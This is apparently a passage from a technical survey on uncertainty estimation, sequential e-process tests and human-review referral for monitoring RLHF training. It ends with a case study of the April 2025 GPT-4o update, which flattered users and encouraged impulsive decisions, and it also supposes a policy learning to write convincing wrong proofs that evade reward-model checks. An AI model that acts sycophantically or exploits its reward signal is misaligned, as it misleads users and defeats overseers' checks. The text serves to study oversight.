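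Ono and colleagues call $\Delta_j$ a "certified" radius, meaning that no smaller change in the reward model's last-layer weights can flip the sign. The radius doesn't give the probability that the true weights are within that distance. They set $\varepsilon$ to a quantile of the $\Delta_j$ values in each batch. At the 40% quantile, which they used in one set of tests, training reverses the sign for 40% of the responses in every batch, however accurate the reward model is.

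SignCert-PO needs no preference data, which helps developers who use someone else's reward model. But it also can't account for which features people's labels have covered. In the earlier length-and-bullets example, the Bayesian head's standard deviation was 0.02 for the kind of pair people had labelled and 0.71 for a pair that differed only in length. SignCert-PO measures uncertainty by distance alone, so it assigns more uncertainty to the labelled kind of pair (1.41) than to the other (1).

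The results are good all the same, especially with small reward models. Ono and colleagues used a larger model in place of human judges and measured how often the trained policy's response beat a human-written one. With a 1-billion-parameter policy on a summarisation task, the win rates were:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% |
| Dr.GRPO, an ordinary group-based method | 21.0% |
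| Variance penalty with an ensemble of three | 6.1% |
| Last-layer method of Zhang, Ton and colleagues | 47.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% |

As the policy drifted, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs fell towards 50% under Dr.GRPO but stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO. The advantage was much smaller with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy (91.2% compared with 89.9%). With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, SignCert-PO scored 66.0%, while another method, which also changes how the reward model is trained, scored 78.3%. SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues made that penalty very small, true reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

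### Choosing which pairs to label

The evidence for using uncertainty to choose labels is mixed, and the best rule depends on what developers do with the labels.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared four rules for choosing two of 100 responses to each prompt. A small Gemini model wrote the responses, and an ensemble of ten small networks estimated their rewards.

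- *Passive* sampling takes two responses at random.
- *Boltzmann* exploration favours responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- *Infomax* takes the pair on which the members' predicted preferences vary most.
- *Double Thompson sampling* takes one random member's favourite response and another random member's favourite.

Double Thompson sampling did best, matching passive sampling's performance at 30,000 labels with about a tenth as many. Infomax started well but fell far behind, possibly because it kept collecting labels for responses that earlier labels had already shown to be poor. Uncertainty helped on one prompt where the simulated judge preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Both Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling got this pair wrong at some stage, but double Thompson sampling still treated the preferred response as possibly better,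 so it collected more evidence and corrected the mistake. As in many of these studies, a larger reward model made the choices in place of people. The language model that wrote the responses also stayed fixed, so the experiment didn't test a full training loop.

Asghari and colleagues tested a full loop in 2026, returning to the infomax rule. Even with randomly chosen pairs, the loop did much better than a single pass of RLHF, and choosing pairs by disagreement improved the win rate further. The large saving in labels therefore comes partly from updating the policy as labels arrive. Their projection of a thousandfold saving at a million labels extrapolates well beyond the data.

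A Bayesian head can also guide labelling. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) draws a reward function from the posterior, selects its favourite response, and pairs it with a rival. A setting $\alpha$ controls the choice of rival, from the most uncertain comparison ($\alpha = 0$) to the strongest competitor ($\alpha = 1$). With a 70-million-parameter model and 1,400 labels from another reward model, accuracy over three runs averaged 59.7% at the best setting and 56.1% with random pairs. The two extreme settings scored 59.6% and 59.3%, so it made almost no difference whether the rival was uncertain or strong. With 3,500 labels, the strongest-competitor rule reached 63.5%, compared with 54.9% for random pairs. However, this was a single run, and the random baseline was less accurate than with 1,400 labels,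 which suggests considerable noise.

The broadest comparison contradicts some of the earlier findings. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 open-weight language models and used a language-model judge to label the chosen pairs. Their bounds again used a tuned multiple of an ensemble's spread. They used each set of labels both to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter policy directly with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on four policy benchmarks and scored 0.290 on a reward-model benchmark.

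| Rule for choosing pairs | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (a large Qwen model's answer against a tiny one's) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling, the winner in 2024, did worse than random selection on both measures. It tends to pick two strong answers, which give a policy trained directly on them little contrast between good and bad. Two other rules favor pairs that differ widely in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling takes the best response under one plausible reward function and the worst under another. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the highest upper bound on the probability that one response beats the other. Policies did better with 5,000 to 10,000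 labels on pairs chosen by these rules than with 60,000 labels on random pairs.

Quality differences seem to matter more than uncertainty here. DeltaQwen produced the best policy without using any uncertainty estimate or judge, but it did badly for reward models, probably because its responses all came from the same two language models. Uncertainty estimates may therefore be most useful for finding large quality differences across varied responses without judging them all.

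These exploration rules don't guarantee that the chosen labels are the most useful, though some guarantees exist for simpler problems. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* directs labels towards the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. When each response is a separate option with its own unknown reward, the total reward lost to inferior choices over $T$ rounds grows at most like $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, where the developer chooses $\beta > 0$. With $\beta = 1$, the bound on the average loss per round halves each time the number of rounds grows eightfold. The bound doesn't cover neural reward models, which have to generalise between responses.

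### Testing a new checkpoint

Whether a new checkpoint beats the old one is a question about a single number, so an e-process can give a real guarantee. The developer freezes both checkpoints, has them answer the same randomly drawn prompts, and asks people which answer is better. The claim to reject is that people prefer the new checkpoint at most half the time. Let $X$ be 1 if the new checkpoint wins, 0 if it loses and ½ for a tie. Each label multiplies the tester's wealth by

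$$1 + \lambda\,(X - \tfrac12),$$

where $\lambda$ is a stake between 0 and 2, set before the label arrives. The developer adopts the new checkpoint if wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, a checkpoint that isn't better has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. The reward model plays no part in the test, so its errors can't affect the guarantee.

With the best stake and no ties, the test typically needs this many labels:

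| True win rate of the new checkpoint | Labels to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 52% | 3,700 |
| 55% | 600 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 70% | 36 |

If training produces a checkpoint every few hours, most improvements will be small, and testing each one could require thousands of labels. Testing only every tenth checkpoint would require fewer labels, because the combined improvement is probably larger and so easier to detect.

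Repeated tests must also share an error budget. With the shrinking error levels described earlier, the tenth test must reach a wealth of 2,200, which takes about 1,500 labels at a win rate of 55%.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* extends such tests to several models at once. Its method, SERPANT, runs e-processes on people's preferences between pairs of models and limits the chance of making *any* false ranking claim, however often the developer checks the results. It uses earlier results to choose the next pair to compare, so that labels go to the models that are hardest to separate. The developer can stop once the evidence identifies the best model or the top few.

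As with the ten languages earlier, the number of labels needed per claim grows much more slowly than the number of claims. Five checkpoints form ten pairs, which gives 20 possible claims that one checkpoint beats another. Testing all 20 raises the required wealth from 20 to 400 but only doubles the number of labels needed to establish a given claim.

The option that looks best often fails such tests. *Deadline-Valid Replay* compared strategies for answering questions under a time limit, such as giving one answer, sampling several or abstaining when unsure. The strategy that looked best varied with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached an e-value of 20; the highest was 3.675. Low e-values aren't evidence that the strategies are equally good.

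If a benchmark has known answers, developers can instead estimate the new checkpoint's accuracy from a sample of the questions. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model will get right. It uses these predictions to choose questions and builds a confidence sequence for average accuracy over the whole benchmark. The sequence is valid even if the predictions are poor, so a developer could adopt the checkpoint as soon as the lower bound passes a required score.

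Simple random sampling was sometimes faster than the adaptive rules for choosing questions. One reason is that the tester must bet cautiously when a rule rarely picks certain questions. In the betting version of the method, suppose the tester is trying to reject an accuracy of 70%. If the least likely question has a tenth of its probability under uniform sampling, the largest safe stake on a higher accuracy falls from 0.59 to 0.09.

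### When to stop sampling answers

Best-of-n sampling usually draws the same number of responses for every prompt, which wastes compute on easy prompts. Singh and Chowdhury's stopping rule, e-RWSC, groups responses by their final answer and stops sampling when one answer clearly has a majority.

1. The first time an answer appears, the rule starts an e-process against the claim that the policy gives this answer at most half the time.
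2. Each later response raises an answer's wealth if it agrees with that answer and otherwise lowers it. A reward model helps to set the stakes, using only earlier responses.
3. The $j$-th distinct answer gets a share $1/(j(j+1))$ of the error budget $\alpha$, the same shrinking shares as before.
4. Sampling stops when an answer's wealth reaches $j(j+1)/\alpha$. If no answer gets there before the sampling limit, the rule takes a vote in which responses with higher reward scores count for more.

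The chance of ever certifying an answer that lacks a majority under the policy is at most $\alpha$. A bad reward model slows the test by making the stakes less efficient, but it can't invalidate this guarantee. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and ideal stakes, certifying the first answer to appear takes about 8 more samples if its true share is 90%, and about 150 if it is 60%.

On MATH500, with a limit of 512 samples, e-RWSC reached 78.0% accuracy using 196 samples on average. Picking the highest-scoring of 512 responses reached 69.8%, and a score-weighted vote on all 512 reached 77.8%. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from voting instead of relying on a single high score, while the e-process avoids more than half of the sampling. The method only works for tasks with short final answers that software can compare.

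The guarantee covers only whether an answer is the policy's majority answer, which can be wrong. The rule certified an answer for 65.2% of the problems, and 94.5% of those answers were correct. About 18 certified answers were wrong, although at most 0.4% of certifications appeared to lack a true majority. If training has led the policy to give the same wrong answer 90% of the time, the rule will usually certify that answer quickly.

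## Using uncertainty to call for human review

Developers can use uncertainty to send a person a single comparison that the reward model seems unable to judge, or to raise an alarm when evidence builds up that something is wrong with the whole stream of outputs. For single comparisons, they only need uncertainty estimates that rank the comparisons usefully. An alarm may halt training, so developers also need to know how often to expect false alarms.

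### Referring a single comparison

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested referring uncertain cases to a language model instead of a person. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 6,800 human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. When the reward model's uncertainty about a pair passed a threshold, the software sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before judging.

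The reward model scores both responses together, so arbitrary constants never arise. Its uncertainty is $u = \sqrt{1 + c\,v}$, where $v$ is the variance of a Bayesian last layer's score for the pair and $c$ is a fixed scale. $u$ measures how far the pair is from the training data, which is a form of epistemic uncertainty. The Welsh legal answers from the earlier example should therefore go to the judge, and the necklace answers should not.

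On RewardBench, referral by uncertainty gave these results:

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

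Uncertain pairs took the judge longer, presumably because they are harder, but judging them for 540 seconds still gave better accuracy than judging random pairs for 541 seconds. On RM-Bench, which is more difficult, sending the judge the 44% of pairs that were uncertain raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%. Sending random pairs instead gave 77.1%, and the judge alone reached 88.1%.

The benefit to a trained policy was much smaller. The policy wrote four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, giving six pairs per prompt. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18% of pairs. Sending the judge about as many random pairs gave 28.5%. These differences may be partly noise, since sending it 6% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, which is worse than using no judge.

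A human referee would be too slow to judge the referred pairs during the current update. DeepSeek-R1 handled 200 requests a minute, so it could judge all 21,363 pairs in under two hours. A person who takes a minute per pair would need about 356 hours, or nine working weeks. The human labels would therefore have to go into the next round's training data. Xu and colleagues suggest this use because referred pairs tend to be ones that earlier labels don't cover.

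People also disagree, but the software treats the judge's verdict as almost certain. If it converts "A is better" to a 99% preference for A, it records a reward difference of 4.6 points. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, which corresponds to a true difference of 0.85 points. If one person is asked, the software would record a 4.6-point difference in favor of A 70% of the time and in favor of B 30% of the time. Developers should therefore treat a person's answer as one more comparison for the reward model to learn from, not as a near-certain verdict.

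Referring uncertain cases for review can't catch confident mistakes, no matter who the reviewer is. For example, all five ensemble members made the same error about the evasive list, so nobody would have reviewed it.

The referral threshold also determines how much work reviewers get. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) first finds the thresholds that keep a measure of risk below a target, then picks one by weighing the remaining failures against the number of interventions. The measure counts accepted failures as a share of *all* runs, so a rule could meet a 5% target by accepting only a tenth of the runs, even if half of those failed. Developers would also need to check the failure rate among accepted runs. The guarantee also requires exchangeable runs, so a changing policy undermines it, as it does with other conformal methods.

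### Flagging a response before it is finished

In tasks with many steps, a reviewer could step in before the policy finishes. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) use scores from a verifier, a model that rates each step. They learn from a few hundred labelled runs how much more likely a sequence of scores is when the final answer is wrong than when it is right. If this likelihood ratio were exact, it would equal the wealth of a tester betting that the answer will be wrong, and Ville's inequality would give the threshold for flagging a run. Because they only estimate the ratio, they set the threshold from the highest values it reached in successful calibration runs.

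On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, E-valuator flagged 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones when its false-alarm limit was set to 40%. Flagging every run that the verifier scored below 40% caught 84% of the failures, but also 60% of the successes. If half of 1,000 runs fail, E-valuator would send a reviewer 390 failing runs and 155 successful ones. A stricter limit requires more calibration data. At a 5% limit, the method needs at least 116 successful runs, and with fewer it never flags anything.

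Stopping flagged runs early also saves computation. On maths problems, the agent used 84% of the original tokens (word pieces), but its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

A single calibrated threshold on the verifier's raw score may work as well as E-valuator. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared such a threshold with two versions of E-valuator. The threshold was competitive at finding failures and raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong maths solution. The E-valuator version that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate at both the 5% and 10% levels with one of the two language models, probably because its likelihood ratios were estimates.

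The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. At a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors found over 90% of the wrong solutions with a specialised maths verifier, but about half with the policy's own token probabilities. All these methods calibrate on runs from the same distribution as the new ones, so developers would have to label new runs and recalibrate after each policy update.

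### Telling a worse policy from a changed judge

Many companies use a language-model judge to score a product's responses and alert staff when the average falls. But the judge's provider may update it without notice, so a lower average can mean either a worse product or a stricter judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with a set of *anchors*, which are fixed items with human labels that never change. The main version works like this:

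1. A cheap judge scores every response, and a strong judge scores a random 30% of them.
2. For each combination of topic and quality, such as the helpfulness of creative writing, a prediction-powered e-process tests whether the strong judge's average has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. After every fifth response, the strong judge re-scores one of 200 anchors, picked at random.
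4. A second set of e-processes tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has changed in either direction.

For each anchor, let $g = (\text{judge's score} - \text{human label} + 1)/2$, which lies between 0 and 1, and let $g_0$ be the average of $g$ before monitoring began. A tester who suspects that the judge has become stricter multiplies their wealth by $1 + \lambda(g_0 - g)$ after each re-scored anchor. If the judge now scores 0.1 lower, $g$ falls by 0.05 on average, so with a stake of $\lambda = 1$ the tester's wealth grows by an average of 5% per anchor.

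A worse product can't affect the anchors, because they don't contain its responses. If the anchors raise an alarm, either the judge has changed or the alarm is one of the permitted 10% of false alarms. A changed judge can affect both tests, though, and the product test may raise its alarm first, so Li adds a *guard window* of $W$ responses. The verdict is "system" only if the product test raises an alarm and the anchors don't raise one before it or within the next $W$ responses. If the anchors do raise one in that time, the verdict is "judge". The verdict is also "judge" when both product and judge change, because a changed judge makes the product test unreliable.

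Li replayed stored scores from HelpSteer2 and from TL;DR, a collection of rated summaries of Reddit posts. Each setting had 60 streams of 1,200 responses, and any change came after response 300.

| Outcome | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from an ordinary test on a rolling window | 75% | 67% |
| False alarms from the anchor e-processes | 3% | 3% |
| New judge version correctly identified | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
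| Stricter judge blamed on the product, $W = 50$ | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| Stricter judge blamed on the product, $W = 300$ | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Large artificial judge change blamed on the product, with few anchors | 48 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The rolling test is common practice, but it raises false alarms because it is applied repeatedly at the 5% level. A classical change detector with a calibrated threshold had few false alarms on HelpSteer2, but it detected the new judge version in only 8% of streams.

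The perfect score for the version change needs qualification. In a separate comparison, Li reports 97% for the same change, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before it. The new version was also slightly more lenient, so it couldn't have triggered the product test, which detects only falling scores. The stricter judge, which was the old model with a harsher prompt, is a better test of whether the method identifies the cause correctly. A wider guard window reduced the mistakes with that judge but delayed the verdict.

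The method failed when it had 50 anchors instead of 200 and the judge re-scored one after every twentieth response instead of every fifth. The less frequent re-scoring was probably the main cause. On HelpSteer2, the 50 anchors took a median of 420 responses, or 21 re-scorings, to raise an alarm, while the 200 anchors took 120 responses, or 24 re-scorings. Both versions needed about the same amount of evidence, but the 50-anchor version collected it four times as slowly, so the product test raised an alarm first.

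Detecting a mild fall in quality in one topic required a separate test for each topic. A test that pooled all topics missed it every time, even when the strong judge scored 30% of responses. With six equally common topics, a fall of 0.3 in one of them lowers the overall average by only 0.05, which is within the permitted margin. Separate tests detected the fall in half the streams at a 20% sampling rate and in almost three quarters at 30%. The anchors are pooled across topics, so a change in the judge that affected only one topic, such as computer code, could go undetected.

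### Buying more labels as evidence grows

Developers don't have to audit at the same rate all the time. In one version of Li's method, the chance of asking the strong judge is

$$a = a_0 + (1-a_0)\min\!\Big(\frac{\text{wealth}}{\text{alarm threshold}},\, 1\Big),$$

where $a_0$ is the minimum rate. The wealth comes from past labels only, so the e-process stays valid.

The audit rate rises late. With $a_0 = 10\%$ and a threshold of 300, it is only 15% when wealth reaches 17, which is halfway to an alarm because wealth grows by multiplication. This fits the results. Starting at 10%, the rule detected a mild fall in quality in 47% of streams, at 28% of the cost of having the strong judge score every response. A fixed 20% rate detected it in 50% of streams at 33% of that cost. Scoring every response with the strong judge detected it in 98% of streams and took about half as long.

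The adaptive rule therefore did about as well as a fixed rate, but alternatives based on the cheap judge did worse. One triggered strong scoring whenever the cheap score was near the alarm level, and it used almost 90% of the resources needed to score everything. Another, from Csillag and colleagues, stayed at its minimum rate because the cheap judge consistently overrated the responses.

If the costly labels come from people, developers may also want to skip the cheap judge for some items. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao et al., 2026) studies how to test whether a failure rate is at a low or a high value. Its policy, SCALE, decides for each item whether to ask an AI judge, a person, or the AI first and then perhaps a person, depending on the AI's report and the evidence so far. When human review is cheap, SCALE uses almost only people, and when it is very expensive, SCALE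 uses almost only the AI. In between, SCALE cost up to 36% less than the cheaper of the human-only and AI-only tests as the price of human review varied, and up to 39% less when the required error rates were very low.

These savings depend on knowing how often the AI judge is wrong. Suppose developers want to test whether the true disagreement rate is 20% or 35%, using an AI judge that correctly classifies 80% of both agreements and disagreements. The judge will report disagreement on 32% of pairs if the true rate is 20%, and on 41% if the true rate is 35%. One human label provides as much evidence as about 3.4 of these reports. Now suppose the policy learns a style that raises the judge's false reports of disagreement from 20% to 31%. The judge will then report disagreement on about 41% of pairs even though the true rate is still 20%. Ham and colleagues estimate the judge's errors from a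 pilot sample that people also label, but in continual training developers would have to repeat the pilot as the policy changes.

### Anchors for a reward model that is meant to change

In continual training, the policy corresponds to Li's product and the reward model to the judge. But developers update the reward model on purpose, so an alarm that it has changed would be useless. They need to test whether it has become worse on the anchors, for example whether it now contradicts clear human preferences on more than 15% of them. They can score every anchor after each update, because scoring a few hundred pairs takes a reward model very little time. The person then replaces the strong judge in the product test by labeling a random sample of the current policy's outputs.

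Results from the two sources would suggest different responses:

| Error on fresh outputs | Error on anchors | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | No sign of a problem | Continue |
| Higher | Higher | The update damaged the reward model | Restore the previous reward model |
| Higher | Stable | The policy has moved to responses that the reward model misjudges | Pause optimisation and label the new responses |
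| Stable | Higher | The reward model has forgotten kinds of response that the policy now rarely writes | Add old comparisons to the training data |

Human standards may also change, for instance when a company rewrites its labelling instructions. Mixing some anchors into the labellers' normal work would show whether people still agree with the old labels.

Anchors can't reveal a new exploit, because the developers chose them before anyone had seen it. Suppose the policy learns in round six to write convincing but wrong proofs. The reward model's error on the anchors could stay at 15% while its error on fresh outputs doubles. Anchors are independent of what the policy writes, which makes them useful for tracing the cause of errors but also prevents them from detecting this one. Li's product test wouldn't help if the reward model supplied the scores, because these would rise as the policy learned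 the exploit. Human labels on current outputs would show the problem.

When developers find an exploit, they can add it to the anchors to check whether a later update brings the error back. This works only if they keep the added pairs out of the training data. They also shouldn't rely too heavily on the anchors when choosing between updates. If they try twenty updates and keep the one with the lowest anchor error, that error will be too low for the same reason that a winning score is too high.

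### Restarting the evidence

An e-process that starts on the first day can be very slow to detect a later problem. In the earlier game against a 20% disagreement rate, each disagreement multiplied wealth by 1.8 and each agreement by 0.8. If the true rate is 10% for the first 1,000 labels, wealth shrinks to about $10^{-62}$ dollars. If the rate then jumps to 35%, the tester needs about 2,400 labels to get back to 1 dollar and then reach 20 dollars, whereas a tester who started when the rate jumped would need 49.

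Adjusting the stake to past results only partly fixes this. A tester who stops betting while the average is below 20% loses little money during the good period. But after the jump, the average over all labels takes another 670 labels to pass 20%, and the tester doesn't bet until then.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new game with a new dollar at every label and add up the wealth from all of them. If $L_t$ is the latest multiplier (here 1.8 or 0.8), the total follows

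$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

During a long run of agreements, the total settles at 4 dollars instead of shrinking towards zero, because each new game adds 1 dollar. When the error rate rises, the money in the newest games grows from 1 dollar. A similar method uses the largest amount in any single game instead of the total.

The tester now puts in a dollar per label, so a total of 20 dollars is no longer strong evidence. If the claim is true, no game makes a profit on average, so the average total when the tester stops is at most the average amount put in, which equals the average number of labels. With an alarm at 10,000 dollars, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 10,000 labels, or ten rounds at 1,000 audit labels per round.

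This is a weaker promise than a 5% chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. Developers can keep the stronger promise by giving the game that starts at label $j$ only $1/(j(j+1))$ dollars, so that all the games together cost at most 1 dollar. The delay then grows slowly with the length of the good period. In the example, where the rate rises after 1,000 labels, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | False alarms | Labels needed after the rise |
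|---|---|---|
| One game from the start | At most 5% chance ever | 2,400 |
| Restarts with shrinking stakes | At most 5% chance ever | 280 |
| Restarts with a full dollar, largest game, alarm at 10,000 | Average wait of at least 10,000 labels | 150 |

If the rise came after 100,000 labels, the version with shrinking stakes would need about 430 labels, while the full-dollar version would still need about 150. The full-dollar version is probably better for a training run with no planned end, as long as a false alarm leads only to a pause and some extra labels.

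Shin and colleagues don't require the data to be independent or identically distributed, so the claim can cover a policy that changes in response to earlier labels. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) applies the largest-game method to systems that keep modifying themselves. Zhou and colleagues' adaptive auditing method also has a version with restarts, which helps an auditor who uses many labels on sound topics before finding a weak one.

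Restarting speeds up an alarm, but developers still need to know what to look for. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tester that learns this from the data. Before each new text arrives, the tester uses past texts to propose a feature that may have become more common, such as bulleted lists, and bets on it. The payoff depends on how strongly the new text shows the feature compared with a reference set from before any change. On three real datasets, the tester found changes faster than monitors that had the same false-alarm rate but used fixed features. The guarantee holds only in the limit of a large reference set, though 30 texts were enough in the experiments.

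This method needs no human labels, so it could run on everything a policy writes. But training is supposed to change what the policy writes, and a new feature may be an improvement. An alarm would therefore be a reason to have people review responses with the new feature, rather than to halt training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough detail to assess what an audit process could have caught.

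The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response.

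An e-process on users' preferences would probably have supported releasing the update too. If 55% of users preferred the new model's replies, the checkpoint test described earlier would have confirmed this after about 600 labels, with a valid guarantee, and more labels would only have made the result more certain. The mistake was to test user preference alone. User ratings had helped to train the model, and similar ratings then helped to decide whether to release it, so the test couldn't reveal a fault in the ratings themselves.

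Reviewers could have found the problem with very few labels by instead asking whether replies told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI published no figures for how common this behaviour was, but if the old model did it in at most 5% of replies and the new one in 15%, a betting test would typically detect the rise after about 43 labelled replies. Checking for 50 different unwanted behaviours at once, with the allowed error rate divided among them, would raise this to about 100.

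However, someone has to put the right behaviour on the list. The company had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, so it could have been listed. The testers' unease could also have started a targeted audit. A vague impression isn't enough to block a release by itself, but it can suggest what to bet on, and the tester can then check it on fresh replies.

Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers would have been less likely to help. Many users clearly approved of flattering replies, so there was no obvious reason for a reward model trained on their ratings to show high uncertainty about those replies. Anchors would have helped only if they included pairs of flattering and balanced replies, labelled by people who had been asked to judge accuracy and the user's interests. Developers could then have scored the pairs with the new *combined* reward before training to check whether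 the flattering replies scored higher.

After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over concerns about behaviour even when user metrics looked good. The withdrawn model's replies could also supply new anchors. If each reply were paired with the earlier version's reply to the same prompt, and the more flattering one labelled, the pairs would show whether a later reward model had started to favour flattery again.
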